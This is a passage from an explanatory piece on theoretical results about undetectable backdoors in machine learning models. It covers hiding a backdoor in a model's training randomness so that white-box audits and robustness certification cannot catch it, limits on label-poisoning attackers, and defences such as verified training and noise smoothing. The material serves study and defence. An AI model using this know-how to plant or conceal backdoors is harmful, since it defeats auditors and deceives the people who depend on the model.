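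A white-box auditor can see everything, including the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to this auditor, but only in simpler models that rely on randomly chosen features. They proved this for a method called random Fourier features, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard, and for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and random incoming weights, assuming that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is hard. The second assumption means that no efficient program can tell pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. In both cases, the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and interferes only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

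For these models, any efficient test must give almost the same results whether or not the network has a backdoor. This includes counting dormant neurons, measuring weights and any combination of such tests. An auditor therefore can't rule out tampering just by inspecting the model.

The theorems do not imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's AI auditors found most of the edits they looked for, none of which was guaranteed to be undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the white-box result to pre-trained image classifiers with several layers, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. However, its proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original rather than the original itself.

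The 2022 results also affect claims about every permitted input. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from one that resists all small changes to its inputs, even though a small change to any input can fool the backdoored one. Under the same assumptions, no efficient method can certify the robust classifier and reject the backdoored one, because doing so would distinguish them. A proof that a particular neuron is inactive would still be valid, but the backdoor could use other neurons.

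*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Such an attacker can plant only a trigger rule that training can learn from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. This result concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and an auditor with only clean data has no examples of the trigger to learn from.

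Since inspection may fail, Goldwasser and colleagues considered ways to make a model safer without finding the backdoor. One is to require proof that the developer ran the agreed training algorithm correctly. The buyer would also have to supply or check the random numbers used in training, because an attacker could hide the backdoor in them. Another is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and combine the answers. This can cancel a small trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger could be, and enough noise to cancel a large one may make the model useless on clean inputs.
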